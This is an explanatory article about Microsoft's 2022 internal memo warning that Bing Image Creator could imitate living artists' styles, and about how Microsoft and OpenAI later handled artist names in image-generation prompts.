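# The Microsoft Ethics and Society team's memo on Bing Image Creator and artists' rights

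## The team and the image generator before release

Microsoft's Ethics and Society team helped product teams put the company's AI principles into practice. In 2022 it warned in an internal memo that Bing Image Creator, a free tool that makes pictures from typed descriptions, could damage both living artists and Microsoft by copying the artists' styles. Outsiders know of the memo through *Microsoft just laid off one of its responsible AI teams*, a March 2023 report in the newsletter Platformer that quoted several passages and broke the news that the team had been eliminated.

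### The Ethics and Society team

Several groups at Microsoft work to keep its AI products in line with its principles. According to Microsoft's training material, the Office of Responsible AI, set up in 2019, writes the company-wide rules, prepares staff and customers to follow them, reviews sensitive uses and works on public policy. A separate group, the Aether Committee, advises senior leaders.

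The Ethics and Society team worked closer to the products. One former employee told Platformer that product staff would read the office's principles and not know how they applied. The team's job, the employee said, was to show them and "to create rules in areas where there were none". In Microsoft's *Responsible innovation*, the team's leader described a staff of user researchers, designers, engineers, psychologists and ethicists who also built tools for other teams.

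One of those tools was a card game called Judgment Call. Players choose a product, real or fictional, and list the people with a stake in it, including those it affects only indirectly and those it leaves out. Each player then draws a rating, a stakeholder and an ethical principle from the deck, according to the method guide *Judgment Call The Game*, and writes a review of the product from that stakeholder's point of view. If the product were an image generator, a player who drew a low rating, a freelance illustrator and the principle of accountability would have to write a complaint from someone who had never used it. The team published the game alongside Harms Modeling, an exercise in listing possible harms and rating their severity and likelihood, and Community Jury, in which product makers meet the people their technology will affect.

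The team was at its largest in 2020, with roughly 30 people. In October 2022, the month Bing Image Creator reached its first test countries, a reorganisation cut it to about seven and moved most of the others elsewhere in Microsoft. Platformer obtained audio of a meeting in which John Montgomery, the corporate vice president of AI, explained the decision to the team. He said people were being moved out because the pressure from Kevin Scott, the chief technology officer, and Satya Nadella, the chief executive, was "very very high" to take OpenAI's latest models and "move them into customers hands at a very high speed". One employee asked him to reconsider, citing the harm the company had already done to society. "Can I reconsider? I don't think I will," Montgomery replied. He also said that the team was "evolving" rather than going away, and that the groups building the products would take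 on more of the work.

About five months later, on 6 March 2023, the remaining members learned on a video call with Montgomery that Microsoft was eliminating the team after all. The decision was part of layoffs that affected 10,000 employees.

The recording is stronger evidence than the anonymous recollections because it preserves a named executive's own words. But in the remarks that Platformer printed, Montgomery was talking about OpenAI's models in general and did not mention Bing Image Creator, so the remarks alone do not show that haste determined any decision about that product.

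Microsoft responded that its investment in responsible AI was growing. The company told Platformer that over six years it had added people in its product teams and in the Office of Responsible AI, and a spokesperson told Fortune that it had expanded the office's "scale and scope." Two months later, Natasha Crampton, who heads the office, wrote in Microsoft's *Reflecting on our responsible AI program* (2023) that nearly 350 people worked on responsible AI, 129 of them full time. She said the company had moved Ethics and Society members into user research and design teams during 2022 to spread their expertise, and that the final cut affected seven people.

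These figures don't really address the former employees' complaint that Microsoft had lost people whose job was to work out what a general principle required of a particular design. A company can hire more people overall while doing less of that work. Crampton would reply that the same specialists could do it from inside the product groups. Joanna Bryson, a professor of ethics and technology at the Hertie School in Berlin, had seen Microsoft embed its principles across the company some years earlier and thought the effort was sincere, but she told Fortune that it was "probably not long-term stable" without the extra team at the centre.

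### How an artist's name steers the picture

Bing Image Creator first ran on DALL-E 2, one of OpenAI's text-to-image models. Users type a prompt describing the image they want, and the model returns new pictures. OpenAI trained DALL-E 2 on hundreds of millions of captioned images from the internet. *Hierarchical Text-Conditional Image Generation with CLIP Latents* (Ramesh, Dhariwal and colleagues, 2022) describes the model's design, which has three main parts.

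The first part, CLIP, learns which words go with which pictures. It has two encoders, one for images and one for text, and each converts its input into a long list of numbers. Training adjusts both encoders until a picture and its own caption produce similar lists, while a picture and an unrelated caption produce different ones. After training, a caption's list is close to the lists for the kinds of picture it describes.

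The second part, the prior, starts from a caption and predicts the list of numbers that a fitting image would have. The third part, the decoder, turns that list into an actual image. It is a diffusion model: it learns by removing random noise from training images, so that later it can begin with pure noise and clean it up in small steps, with the list of numbers guiding the result. Two further models enlarge the small picture that comes out. If y is the caption, z the list of numbers for an image and x the image itself, the whole process is

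P(x | y) = P(x | z, y) × P(z | y)

The last term is the prior's work and the middle term is the decoder's.

This design handles an artist's name like any other word. If many training captions contain the name, CLIP associates it with whatever those pictures have in common, which may be a palette, a kind of brushwork or a favourite subject. Ramesh and colleagues noted that CLIP's representations capture style as well as content. In one test, the decoder produced variations on a painting that kept its surrealism but changed the details. Several of their sample prompts end in "artstation", the name of a website where professional artists post portfolios.

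A user might type the prompt "Greg Rutkowski, painting". Rutkowski is a Polish digital artist who paints fantasy landscapes in a classical manner for games such as Magic: The Gathering. The text encoder converts the prompt into a position on the map. "Painting" moves that position towards painted images and away from photographs, and the name moves it towards images whose captions mention Rutkowski. The prompt gives no subject, so the prior adds one, most likely something that images captioned with his name tend to show, perhaps a dragon or a castle. The decoder then draws a new picture to match. If the user asked instead for a detailed kitchen scene "in the style of Greg Rutkowski", the model would have many other details to match, and the name would affect the picture less.

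Measurements support this, although most of them concern Stable Diffusion, a rival to DALL-E that outsiders can study because the model and its training data are open. *Identifying Prompted Artist Names from Generated Images* (Su, Shechtman and colleagues, 2025) scored the similarity of pairs of generated images whose prompts differed only in whether they included an artist's name. For one version of Stable Diffusion, the average similarity was 0.57 with short prompts and 0.74 with long ones. The name changed the picture more when the prompt contained little else, and a prompt made only of a name and a medium is even shorter than the short prompts in the study.

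Casper, Guo and colleagues (2023), in *Measuring the Success of Diffusion Models at Imitating Human Artists*, used almost exactly that kind of prompt. They chose 70 living artists who published or sold their work online, asked Stable Diffusion for "Artwork from" each of them, and had CLIP pick the artist from 73 possible labels. CLIP picked correctly 81% of the time, compared with 8.6% when invented names replaced the artists' names and 1.4% expected from random guessing. Stable Diffusion relies on a CLIP-style encoder, so CLIP may share some of its associations between names and looks. A second test compared the generated images with the artists' real works. For 63 of the 70 artists, the real work was significantly closer to imitations of that artist than to imitations of the others. These results are good evidence of a recognisable likeness, but they don't show that a buyer would mistake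 an imitation for an original.

The effect depends on how much of an artist's work the training data contains. In *How Many Van Goghs Does It Take to Van Gogh?*, Verma, Rassin and colleagues (2024) compared hundreds of art styles and faces to find how many training images Stable Diffusion needed before it began to imitate them recognisably. They estimated 200 to 600. Training new models to check this directly would have cost too much, so the estimate assumes that different styles are comparable and that every image contributes equally. If it is roughly right, an illustrator with a large online portfolio is much more exposed to imitation than an artist with a few dozen pictures online.

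Developers can also weaken the link between an artist's name and style. Somepalli, Gupta and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Style Similarity in Diffusion Models*, inferred that Stable Diffusion 2.1 had lost some artists' styles that version 1.4 could produce. Su and colleagues found that artists' names often had little or no effect in two newer open models, Stable Diffusion 3.5 and Flux, possibly because the developers had filtered the training data. They added that a user might still get the style by describing it.

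### Style imitation and replication

A model can imitate an artist's style by making a new image that looks like the artist's work without reproducing any one piece. This differs from replication, in which the model produces an image that closely matches a particular existing work. Every result in the previous paragraphs concerns style imitation.

OpenAI treated the copying of training images as a defect and worked to remove it. Its engineers ran 50,000 prompts from the training data through a predecessor of DALL-E 2 and checked the closest matches by hand. They found a few hundred true copies, a rate below 1%. Nearly all were simple vector graphics, and all had near-duplicates in the training data. Removing near-duplicates shrank the dataset by almost a quarter. When OpenAI repeated the search on a model trained on the remaining images, it found no copies.

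This is reassuring about replication, at least for the prompts OpenAI tried. Stable Diffusion, another developer's model, did worse. *Diffusion Art or Digital Forgery?* (2022) found that it plainly copied some of its training images. But the remedy does very little about style imitation, because deleting repeated copies of one painting leaves the artist's other paintings in the data, with the artist's name still in their captions. *DALL·E 2*, OpenAI's page introducing the model, advertised the model's ability to combine "concepts, attributes, and styles". The safeguards listed there covered violent, hateful, adult and political content and realistic faces of real people, but did not mention artists.

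The distinction matters in law because copyright attaches to particular works. Casper and colleagues cite *Newton v. Diamond*, a 2004 US appeals court decision under which infringement depends on how significant the copied portion is in relation to the plaintiff's whole work. An artist can compare a painting with a near-copy of it, but one whose style appears in thousands of new pictures may have no single painting to point to, even if the loss of commissions is just as large. The boundary is not always sharp, and *Mitigating Memorization in Text-to-Image Diffusion via Region-Aware Prompt Augmentation* (2026) describes copying as a range from near-duplicates to echoes of style.

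### The artists' protests of 2022

Style imitation brought artists into the argument in 2022, and Rutkowski became the best-known case. Stable Diffusion came out in late August. By mid-September his name had appeared in prompts around 93,000 times on Lexica, a website that tracked more than 10 million Stable Diffusion images and their prompts, according to MIT Technology Review's *This artist is dominating AI-generated art. And he’s not happy about it* (2022). The names of Picasso, Michelangelo and Leonardo da Vinci had each appeared about 2,000 times or fewer.

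He was popular because he had posted many high-quality images on ArtStation, and because an earlier generator, Disco Diffusion, had offered his name as an example prompt. He had also written English descriptions of his pictures, which help people who use screen readers. The descriptions made the pictures easy to scrape and provided labels for training the model.

Rutkowski was surprised at first, and thought the attention might bring him a new audience. Then he searched for his name and found images attributed to him that he had not made. After only a month, he expected AI pictures to soon bury his real work in search results. He did not blame the people typing his name into prompts, for whom it was "a cool experiment", but said it was "starting to look like a threat to our careers". Apart from any lost commissions, potential clients who look him up may judge him by pictures he never made.

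Other artists objected to the training itself. Karla Ortiz, a San Francisco illustrator who found her work in Stable Diffusion's training data, warned of lost income and argued that art is so closely tied to a person that its use also raises privacy questions. She suggested that companies train on public-domain images and partner with museums and artists. Carolyn Henderson, who manages her husband Steve's painting career, emailed Stability AI, the company behind Stable Diffusion, asking it to remove his work, and got no answer. The company's chief technology officer, Tom Mason, referred such requests to LAION, the German nonprofit that had compiled the data.

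The complaints concerned Stable Diffusion and Midjourney, another image generator, more than any Microsoft product, but they were public a month before Bing Image Creator's first release. Platformer dates the memo only to 2022, so it is unclear whether its writers knew about the protests or reached the same worry through their own tests.

That autumn, Rutkowski and other artists asked Stability AI to remove their work from its models. Dupré reported the following year in *Guy Puts Artist Back Into AI System* that somebody had built an image generator devoted to Rutkowski's style anyway.

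## What the memo warned and proposed in 2022

Platformer's account of the memo takes up only a few paragraphs. It includes four quotations, about 150 words in total, and a brief description of two proposals. Neither Platformer nor Microsoft has published the document, and Platformer did not name its authors or recipients. The memo may have contained caveats, test details or further warnings that the reporters left out. The quotations are probably genuine, since Microsoft's reply, as Platformer reported it, did not dispute them. The company said it had modified the tool to address concerns raised in the memo.

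### Pictures from a name and a medium

The memo's most specific claim came from a test of Bing Image Creator. The testers used prompts containing only an artist's name and a medium (painting, print, photography or sculpture). The researchers wrote that the resulting pictures were "almost impossible to differentiate from the original works". If that was right, anyone could imitate an artist with no skill and hardly any effort, and people who wanted a picture in that artist's style had less reason to pay the artist.

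The quotation omits most of what a reader would need to judge the test, including how many artists and images were tested and whether the artists were famous or still alive. It is also unclear who compared the pictures, and whether they looked at typical results or only the best ones. These details matter because a test of five well-known painters would show little about working illustrators, and a product designer glancing at thumbnails is easier to fool than an art dealer.

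The phrase "original works" is also ambiguous, since it could refer to style imitation or replication. Style imitation is more likely because the prompts didn't name a particular work.

The choice of judges matters because people disagree about style. In *StyleJudge* (2026), human raters scored how well images matched a style and agreed only weakly, at 0.25 on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. CLIP's similarity scores tracked the human ratings even less well, at about 0.17, which is a reason for some caution about studies that measure imitation with CLIP.

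In a related study, *A Critical Assessment of Modern Generative Models' Ability to Replicate Artistic Styles*, Asperti's group at the University of Bologna gave 73 prompts to 12 image generators and kept 953 of the better results (Asperti, George and colleagues, 2025). About 600 participants, mostly students and colleagues without formal training in art criticism, each saw 20 pictures, some generated and some real paintings from the National Gallery of Art in Washington. They took about 28% of the generated pictures and about 80% of the real paintings for human work, so they could usually tell the difference. They mistook 30% of the pictures from DALL-E 3, a later model than the one Microsoft's testers used, for human work. The highest rate was 49%, for Ideogram.

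These results are evidence against "almost impossible to differentiate" as a general description, but the test was not the same. The prompts were long, and most asked for a historical style rather than a particular living artist. Participants had to spot a machine-made picture, while a buyer of contemporary digital art might care only whether a picture looked like the artist's work. The generators also did better with twentieth-century styles (33%) than with eighteenth-century ones (22%).

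In *Rethinking Artistic Copyright Infringements in the Era of Text-to-Image Generative Models*, Moayeri, Basu and colleagues (2024) tested whether a classifier could recognise individual artists in AI-generated pictures. They collected about 91,000 paintings by 372 artists, each with at least 100 works, and trained the classifier to identify who had made them. An artist counted as recognised if the classifier attributed at least half of a set of pictures to that artist. It recognised 89.3% of the artists from real works it had not seen. The researchers then prompted three generators, two of them versions of Stable Diffusion, with the titles of real works and the artists' names. From the resulting pictures, the classifier recognised 20.2% of the artists on average.

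That is much lower than the 81% that Casper and colleagues found, partly because the tests differed. Moayeri's classifier had many more artists to choose from and had to get half of each set right, and the titles gave the generators details to follow besides the name. Even under the harder test, for 16 artists the classifier attributed at least three-quarters of the generated pictures to the right artist. Most of the examples Moayeri and colleagues gave were famous dead artists, such as Van Gogh and Monet, but they also named two living artists, Cindy Sherman and Jacek Yerka.

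The number of training images probably explains part of this variation. Verma and colleagues' estimated threshold of 200 to 600 images covers both faces and art styles. Their estimates for art styles alone were lower, from 112 to 241, depending on the version of Stable Diffusion and the set of styles. They generated 1,000 pictures per style from prompts that closely resemble the memo's, such as "A painting in the style of" followed by a name. They then compared the pictures with the training images to find the number of training images at which similarity jumped. Encouragingly, an art expert who rated pictures in 20 of the styles agreed with the estimated threshold 95% of the time, though only one expert did the rating.

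Very little of this research used DALL-E 2. Su and colleagues cite an earlier collection of 8,519 DALL-E 2 pictures, but it covers only five artists. Based on the results from other models, the memo's claim was probably too strong for artists in general but close to the truth for some, particularly those with hundreds of captioned pictures online.

### Damage to the artist and to Microsoft

The researchers also warned of "brand damage, both to the artist and their financial stakeholders" and of bad publicity for Microsoft once artists complained. They called the risk "real and significant enough to require redress before it damages Microsoft's brand".

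An artist's name helps sell the work because buyers associate it with a recognisable look. If free imitations become common, that look is no longer scarce, and the artist loses income, as do the galleries, publishers and agents who earn money from the artist. Artists who notice the imitations will complain, in this case about Microsoft.

The quotation includes no estimate of lost income or example of an artist who had lost work. "Redress" could mean paying artists, changing the product or simply preparing a public response. The deadline is based on when Microsoft's brand would suffer rather than when artists would. That may only reflect the audience, since a team that needs product managers to act has good reason to describe a harm as a business risk. Platformer described the whole document as a memo about brand risks.

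The prediction that artists would object was a safe one, because Rutkowski and others were already objecting by September 2022. The objections have become more organised since then. *I Just Don't Want My Work Being Fed Into The AI Blender* (2026) describes artists who withhold or delete their work to keep it out of training data, and others who share misleading data to spoil it. These protests concern generative AI as a whole, so they support the memo's general expectation but don't show that Bing Image Creator hurt Microsoft's reputation.

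### Ownership and "mathematically replicates"

Third, the researchers warned that if a generator "mathematically replicates images of works", it is "ethically suspect" to suggest that the user fully owns the result.

Taken literally, the phrase describes something these models rarely do. *How Diffusion Models Memorize* (2025) describes an image as memorised when a model produces nearly identical copies of it in response to the image's own training caption, even from different random starting points. *Cyclic Denoising Reveals Ultrastable Memories in Diffusion Models* (2026) describes the standard search for such images in Stable Diffusion. Researchers chose captions of images that appeared many times in the training data, generated 500 pictures from each caption and looked for captions where at least 10 of the 500 were near-duplicates of one another. They then checked these near-duplicates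 against the training images and confirmed 94 copies by a strict numerical measure and 109 by eye.

These numbers are tiny compared with the billions of images in the collection that Stable Diffusion's training data came from. They are also minimum counts, because the searchers tried only captions that seemed likely to work. The problem persists in later models. *GenAI Confessions* (2025) used 10 images that Midjourney version 6 appeared to have memorised.

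Repetition is the main cause. *From Modes to Memories* (2026) compared two copies of a small model, one trained with some images repeated and the other without the repeats. It measured how much noise an image could withstand before the model stopped returning to it. Images that appeared once scored 0.142, almost the same as images the model had never seen (0.137), while images that appeared eight or more times scored between 1.04 and 1.43. The exact threshold may well differ in a large commercial model, but the pattern fits OpenAI's experience with near-duplicates.

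An illustrator's portfolio piece that appears on one website is therefore at low risk of replication, while a famous painting reproduced on thousands of sites is at higher risk. Exact copies are unusual even for famous paintings. Moayeri and colleagues asked for 1,500 of Van Gogh's works by title, and the great majority of the results were far from duplicates, though they consistently showed his style.

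*Diffusion Models Preferentially Memorize Prototypical Examples* (2026) points out that repetition does not explain every case, and that measures that compare whole images can miss a copied figure or background. The memo's authors may have used "replicates" loosely to mean a calculation that reproduces the features of an artist's work.

Their ethical argument does not really depend on the word. A user who types an artist's name and a medium has contributed almost nothing to the picture, while the artist spent years developing the look that makes it desirable. Human painters, the usual counterexample, also learn from other people's styles and own what they paint, but they do the painting themselves. The memo's objection is strongest for the very short prompts the team tested and weakens as users supply more of the subject, composition and editing.

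### The ownership terms and the memo's date

Platformer connected this warning to a change in OpenAI's terms that gave users "full ownership rights to the images you create with DALL-E". The timing of that change makes it difficult to tell when the memo was written.

In July 2022 OpenAI had offered users narrower rights. OpenAI's *DALL·E now available in beta* (2022) gave them "full usage rights to commercialize" their images, including the right to reprint and sell them. But that month's terms, preserved in *Mapping the Stochastic Penal Colony* (2026), included the sentence "you agree that OpenAI owns all Generations", meaning the images. Users received exclusive rights to reproduce and display their images, and could lose those rights if they broke the rules. A Quartz article written after 15 September still described OpenAI as the owner.

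OpenAI changed its terms at the beginning of November. Terms dated 3 November assigned all OpenAI's rights in the images to the user, according to the law firm Browne Jacobson's *AI generated designs on retail products* (2022). *Mapping the Stochastic Penal Colony* records that OpenAI withdrew the old terms on 4 November. Nono.MA's blog post from the next day, *DALL·E is now available as an API* (2022), reproduces OpenAI's notice to users, with the same words about "full ownership rights" that Platformer quoted.

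Even the new terms gave users less than the notice suggested. They settled ownership only between the user and OpenAI, and could not remove any claim an artist might have. *The Mirage of Artificial Intelligence Terms of Use Restrictions* (2024) describes developers as handing over whatever rights they hold in the output, if any. Browne Jacobson warned that OpenAI did not guarantee that the images were free to use.

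Bing Image Creator's preview began on 20 October, the date of Microsoft's post about the tool. Platformer wrote that the tool launched in test countries "anyway" after employees made their proposals, which suggests the memo came first. But the memo's passage about ownership seems to respond to a change OpenAI announced two weeks after the preview began.

Several explanations would fit, though all of them are inference:

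- The team wrote the memo before the preview and added the ownership passage in November.
- The team wrote all of it after the first preview and before the wider release, and the "launch" in the later accounts means that release or an expansion to more test countries.
- Microsoft staff knew about OpenAI's new terms in advance, which is plausible given how closely the companies were working together.
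- The authors were describing the July terms loosely, and Platformer connected their words to the November change.

The last explanation seems the weakest, because the memo's phrase "full ownership rights" matches the November notice exactly and contradicts the July terms. It is hard to choose among the others, but which one is correct affects how serious the criticism of Microsoft is. If the memo came before 20 October, Microsoft had the warning when it first opened the tool to the public. If it came in November, the warning could only have influenced what Microsoft did afterwards, and the memo's authors were probably among the roughly seven people who remained on the team after the October reorganisation.

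### Training without consent

The memo's remaining warning was about the training data. It said that few artists had probably agreed to let anyone train a model on their work, and that many did not yet know a generator could make variations of their online images in seconds. Artists who don't know about a use can't agree to it or object in time to prevent it.

The researchers presented both points only as likely. It is unclear from the quotation whether they had examined OpenAI's training data or spoken to any artists, or what they would have accepted as consent. Their first point was still almost certainly right, given the size of OpenAI's training set. *I Just Don't Want My Work Being Fed Into The AI Blender* likewise describes major AI companies as scraping work without regard for independent artists' consent.

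"Variations" may refer to a feature of OpenAI's own DALL-E service that let users upload a picture and receive new versions of it. With it, someone could imitate an artist whose work had never been in the training data. OpenAI's July 2022 content policy barred users from uploading images they had no right to use, but did not prohibit asking for a living artist's style.

### Blocking names and selling originals

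Platformer described two of the possible remedies that the researchers listed. Microsoft could block people from using living artists' names in prompts, or create a marketplace that would offer an artist's own work when someone searched for the artist's name. Employees said that Microsoft did neither. Platformer introduced these examples with the word "including", which implies that the list was longer, but the other items are not public.

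A name block would check each prompt against a list of living artists before the model produced anything, and refuse the prompt if it found a match. This is an ordinary safeguard. *Evaluating Intellectual Property Guardrails of Generative Image Models* (Hoag, Modas and colleagues, 2026) mentions blocklists and prompt classifiers among the measures developers may use, along with checks on the finished image.

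The block would address the problem the testers had found with very short prompts. It would also protect artists who had never heard of Bing Image Creator, since they would not have to ask. But someone would have to compile the list, and one based on fame would omit many working illustrators who have enough pictures online for a model to imitate them. Any list would also need to include pen names and distinguish artists from other people with the same name. Verma and colleagues found that they had seriously undercounted some artists' training images because captions used another version of the name.

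Refusals would make the product less useful. In a random sample of 10,000 Midjourney prompts, Su and colleagues found that about a quarter named at least one artist. The proposed block would not have applied to some of those artists because they were dead, but a generator that rejected even a tenth of its prompts would annoy many users. The block might also stop artists from experimenting with their own styles.

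The more basic weakness is that a user can describe a style without naming anyone. Checking the finished picture could help, but an artist's style is hard for software to recognise in pictures made from complex prompts, and Su and colleagues had the most difficulty when a prompt combined several artists. Results for other protected material are also discouraging. In March 2026, Hoag and colleagues tested 14 generators with 1,809 prompts about 201 characters, celebrities and logos. All 11 privately run models refused some requests, but every model tested readily produced recognisable protected material. The test did not include artists' styles, which are less clearly defined than a cartoon character and probably harder to police.

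Blocking artists' names also doesn't undo the model's training. Hoag and colleagues argue that such safeguards in general don't change the fact that a model has already learned from protected work.

The marketplace would have made use of Microsoft's search engine. OpenAI's *DALL·E API now available in public beta* (2022) described Image Creator as a way for Bing users to make a picture when web results did not have what they wanted. Somebody who searched for a painter could instead have seen the painter's prints or originals for sale. Microsoft could also have combined the two proposals, so that a refused prompt led to the artist's shop, although Platformer's account does not indicate whether the team intended this.

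For artists who sell finished works, the marketplace could turn some of the interest in their names into income, which a block alone would not do. It would do less for the many game and book illustrators who live mainly on commissions. A client who needs a new dragon for a book cover can't use an existing print, but could use a generated imitation instead of hiring the artist. Many other users want a free picture for a birthday card and would not buy anything.

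Platformer described the proposal in one sentence and did not say whether artists would have to sign up, who would check that the seller was the artist, or what share Microsoft would take. Artists whose pictures had helped train the model, and whose style users requested every day, would still receive nothing unless somebody bought a print of their own work.

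## How Microsoft released and changed the product, October 2022 to 2026

### The preview and the disputed changes

Microsoft first opened Bing Image Creator to the public on 20 October 2022 as a limited preview in "a small set of geographies". Liat Ben-Zur, a corporate vice president, wrote in *Our commitment to making the new Image Creator from Microsoft Bing* that the company was "intentionally taking" its time to learn from users before a wider release.

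Some of the safeguards Ben-Zur described came from OpenAI, whose filters blocked violent, adult and political images. Microsoft also said it would not show the text of a prompt inside a picture and might distort faces. Ben-Zur did not mention artists, and none of these safeguards would have affected the short prompts that worried the Ethics and Society team.

Employees later told Platformer that Microsoft had adopted neither the name block nor the marketplace. Microsoft told Platformer that it had modified the tool before launch to address the memo's concerns, and that the memo had led to further work by its responsible AI team.

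Both accounts could be true, because the employees were talking about two proposals from a longer list and Microsoft did not say what it had changed. It might have adopted a smaller item from the list, or tightened a filter that had little to do with artists.

Public evidence supports what the employees said about the name block, because Bing Image Creator still accepted living artists' names a year later. Microsoft also announced no marketplace when it released the tool. But outsiders can't check Microsoft's claim without knowing which change the company meant.

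Platformer's report came out about a week before the worldwide release, when, as Gizmodo noted, the tool was not yet available in the United States. The "launch" Microsoft referred to was therefore probably the October preview or a later expansion into more test countries.

### The worldwide release and the opt-out request

On 21 March 2023 Microsoft made the tool available in English to Bing users worldwide, added it to the Edge browser and began adding it to the Bing chatbot. In *Create images with your words*, Microsoft invited people to describe a picture, add some context and choose an art style. It said it would block prompts likely to produce harmful images and put a small Bing icon in the corner of each picture. It also mentioned "additional protections" beyond OpenAI's, but none of its examples concerned artists.

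The tool's help page included one sentence about artists. In the early version quoted in PC Gamer's *Bing's AI image generator allows artists to 'limit' its access*, Microsoft said it would "allow living artists to report their name to us" so that it could limit images associated with that name. PC Gamer's writer thought the sentence felt "almost like an afterthought" and pointed out that limiting images is not the same as blocking them.

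By May 2024 Microsoft had extended the offer to celebrities and organisations, expanded it to cover brands as well as names, and directed people to its Report a Concern form. The sentence making this offer was still in Microsoft's *Frequently asked questions* on 25 June 2026. Microsoft still offered only to "limit" the images, without explaining whether it would refuse every prompt containing the name, remove the name from the prompt or do something weaker.

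It is unclear whether the offer still stands. A copy of Microsoft's *Frequently asked questions* from 25 August 2026 lacks the sentence and the whole answer about responsible AI. But it also lacks the instructions for deleting an account, which another answer tells readers to follow. The copy may therefore be incomplete, so it is weak evidence that Microsoft withdrew the offer.

An opt-out request could be the change Microsoft meant in its answer to Platformer, although there is no direct evidence of that. Unlike the name block, it requires the artist to act. The artist's name keeps working in prompts until the artist learns about the tool, finds the form, applies and gets approval. The artists the memo described as unaware of image generators are the least likely to apply.

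The opt-out request avoids some of the name block's problems, because artists identify themselves and those who don't mind imitations can leave their names usable. Microsoft could have combined the two by automatically blocking the names of well-known living artists and letting other artists add theirs.

Blocking names was technically feasible. 404 Media found that Bing Image Creator refused any prompt containing "Julius Caesar" or "Marcus Aurelius", even a request for Julius Caesar petting a cat, but accepted "Caesar" and "Aurelius" on their own. The reason for the block was unknown, but the pattern suggests a filter that looked for full names. Such a filter can be clumsy, since this one stopped harmless pictures and users could get around it by leaving out half the name.

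### OpenAI's refusals and whether they reached Bing

In October 2023 OpenAI adopted a measure similar to the memo's name block. In the *DALL·E 3 System Card* (2023), which covers the new model's risks and safeguards, OpenAI acknowledged that the model could imitate some artists when a prompt included their names. OpenAI said it had added a refusal for requests in the style of a living artist and would keep a blocklist of living artists' names.

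Bing Image Creator had started using DALL-E 3 by then, but the refusal does not seem to have carried over. In *Hands on with Bing Image Creator*, Furze (2023) asked for an illustration in the style of Kelly McKernan and a comic strip in the style of Sarah Andersen, and Bing produced both. McKernan and Andersen are living American artists who were suing companies behind image generators at the time. Bing refused to make a portrait of Britney Spears in the style of the photographer Annie Leibovitz, but Furze attributed this to Spears being a celebrity, not to the use of Leibovitz's style.

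This was one person trying a handful of prompts, but the result is more informative because anyone listing living artists who objected to imitation would have had good reason to include McKernan and Andersen. Bleeding Cool's *ChatGPT Won't Copy Artist Styles Including Jim Lee & Frank Frazetta* reported a similar difference between the two services. ChatGPT refused to draw a caped crusader in the style of Jim Lee, a living comics artist, while Bing's version of DALL-E 3 drew it.

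This is probably because much of the safeguard was in ChatGPT rather than in DALL-E 3. When someone asks ChatGPT for a picture, it first rewrites the request as a more detailed prompt for the image model. The programmer Simon Willison (2023) published the instructions for this step. ChatGPT was to replace the name of any artist who had produced work in the last 100 years with three adjectives, an artistic movement and a medium. A request for a portrait in the style of Frida Kahlo might become one for a vivid, symbolic, intimate portrait in oils with a surrealist influence.

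Those instructions would not have applied to the same request in Bing Image Creator, because the user was not using ChatGPT. OpenAI noted that its testers could get different results from ChatGPT and from its service for developers because the safeguards sometimes differed. A text blocklist could still have worked in Bing, but either Microsoft did not use OpenAI's list of artists or the list did not yet include the names people tested.

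Even ChatGPT did not consistently follow the rule in its instructions. When Craner (2023), who taught workshops on AI, asked it to refer to Matisse on 24 October 2023, it refused because he was too recent. A week later it accepted a similar request and wrote two prompts, one of which contained the words "in the style of Henri Matisse". Matisse died in 1954, so this was not a failure to protect a living artist.

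OpenAI kept the refusal in March 2025, when it released a new image generator in its GPT-4o model. eWeek's *OpenAI Halts Studio Ghibli-Style Images Trend* quoted the company as saying the refusal applied to any attempt to imitate "the style of a living artist". Within days of the release, people were turning their photographs into scenes that resembled the films of Studio Ghibli, the Japanese animation studio that made *Spirited Away*. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, changed his profile picture to one in the same style.

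Some users then began to see copyright warnings. In tests for The Decoder's *OpenAI blocks artist names in image prompts but allows studio styles*, ChatGPT refused some requests for Ghibli-style pictures and fulfilled others. OpenAI said it still blocked the styles of "individual living artists" but permitted "broader studio styles".

The distinction between a studio's style and an individual artist's has some merit, because a studio's look is the work of many people and a large studio can defend itself better than a freelance painter can. But individual artists still create that look, and many people associate Ghibli's with its co-founder Hayao Miyazaki, who is alive. If ChatGPT refuses a prompt that names Miyazaki, a user can type the studio's name and get much the same result. The memo's concern about imitation would apply to both prompts.

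Microsoft had added GPT-4o to Bing Image Creator by November 2025. It is harder to tell whether the refusal applied there than it was for DALL-E 3, because GPT-4o interprets the request and makes the picture itself. A refusal learned in training might carry over to Bing, but one written into ChatGPT's instructions would not. OpenAI described its own policy in its statement and did not mention Microsoft's product.

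The Bing content policy online in March 2026 banned sexual, violent, hateful and deceptive images, among others, but had no rule about artists' names or styles. OpenAI has also become less explicit. Its *ChatGPT Images 2.5 System Card* (2026) reports tests for sexual content, hate, violence and several other harms, but does not discuss artists' styles. That omission doesn't prove OpenAI has stopped refusing to imitate them.

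### Microsoft's own image models

In late 2025 Microsoft began to replace OpenAI's models with its own. According to Microsoft's *Introducing MAI Image 1, debuting in the top 10 on LMArena* (2025), the company added its first in-house image model to Bing on 4 November 2025, as an option alongside DALL-E 3 and GPT-4o. MAI-Image-2 began to reach Bing Image Creator in March 2026, and Microsoft released MAI-Image-2.5 in June. By July, Microsoft's *Introducing MAI Image 2.5 Pro and MAI Voice 2 Flash* described the tool as "100% in-house by default".

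Using its own models makes Microsoft more directly responsible for the problems described in the memo. Microsoft now decides which pictures to collect, how to caption them and which requests the model should refuse. In 2022, OpenAI had chosen the training data and trained the model, and Microsoft could at most add filters around it.

DALL-E 3 is no longer the default in Bing, and Microsoft has probably removed it altogether, though the date is unclear. In May 2026 Microsoft told users that DALL-E 3 would "retire in the coming weeks". The August copy of the help page still listed it as a choice, even though Microsoft had added a newer MAI model to the same list. At least part of that page was probably out of date, because it said that GPT-4o handled all image editing, while Microsoft had announced in July that its own model did. OpenAI was withdrawing DALL-E from its own services at around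 the same time. Tom's Guide's *You have until August 30 to save your ChatGPT DALL-E images* reported that OpenAI had already closed the version for developers.

The fullest account of how Microsoft trains and restricts these models covers MAI-Image-2.6, released in August 2026. That model succeeded the one that became Bing's default, but Microsoft did not list Bing among the first places to offer it. gen-ai.news' *Microsoft Launches MAI Image 2.7 Among Seven In-House Models at Ignite* (2026) reported that a newer version launched in November.

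Microsoft's *MAI-Image-2.6 / MAI-Image-2.6-Flash Model Card* (2026) lists the "replication of trademarked or other protected material" as a common risk of image generators and describes filters for both prompts and finished pictures. It does not mention artists or the imitation of their styles, and it gives no results for copying or style imitation. A filter that blocks Mickey Mouse may not block a new landscape that looks like the work of a living painter.

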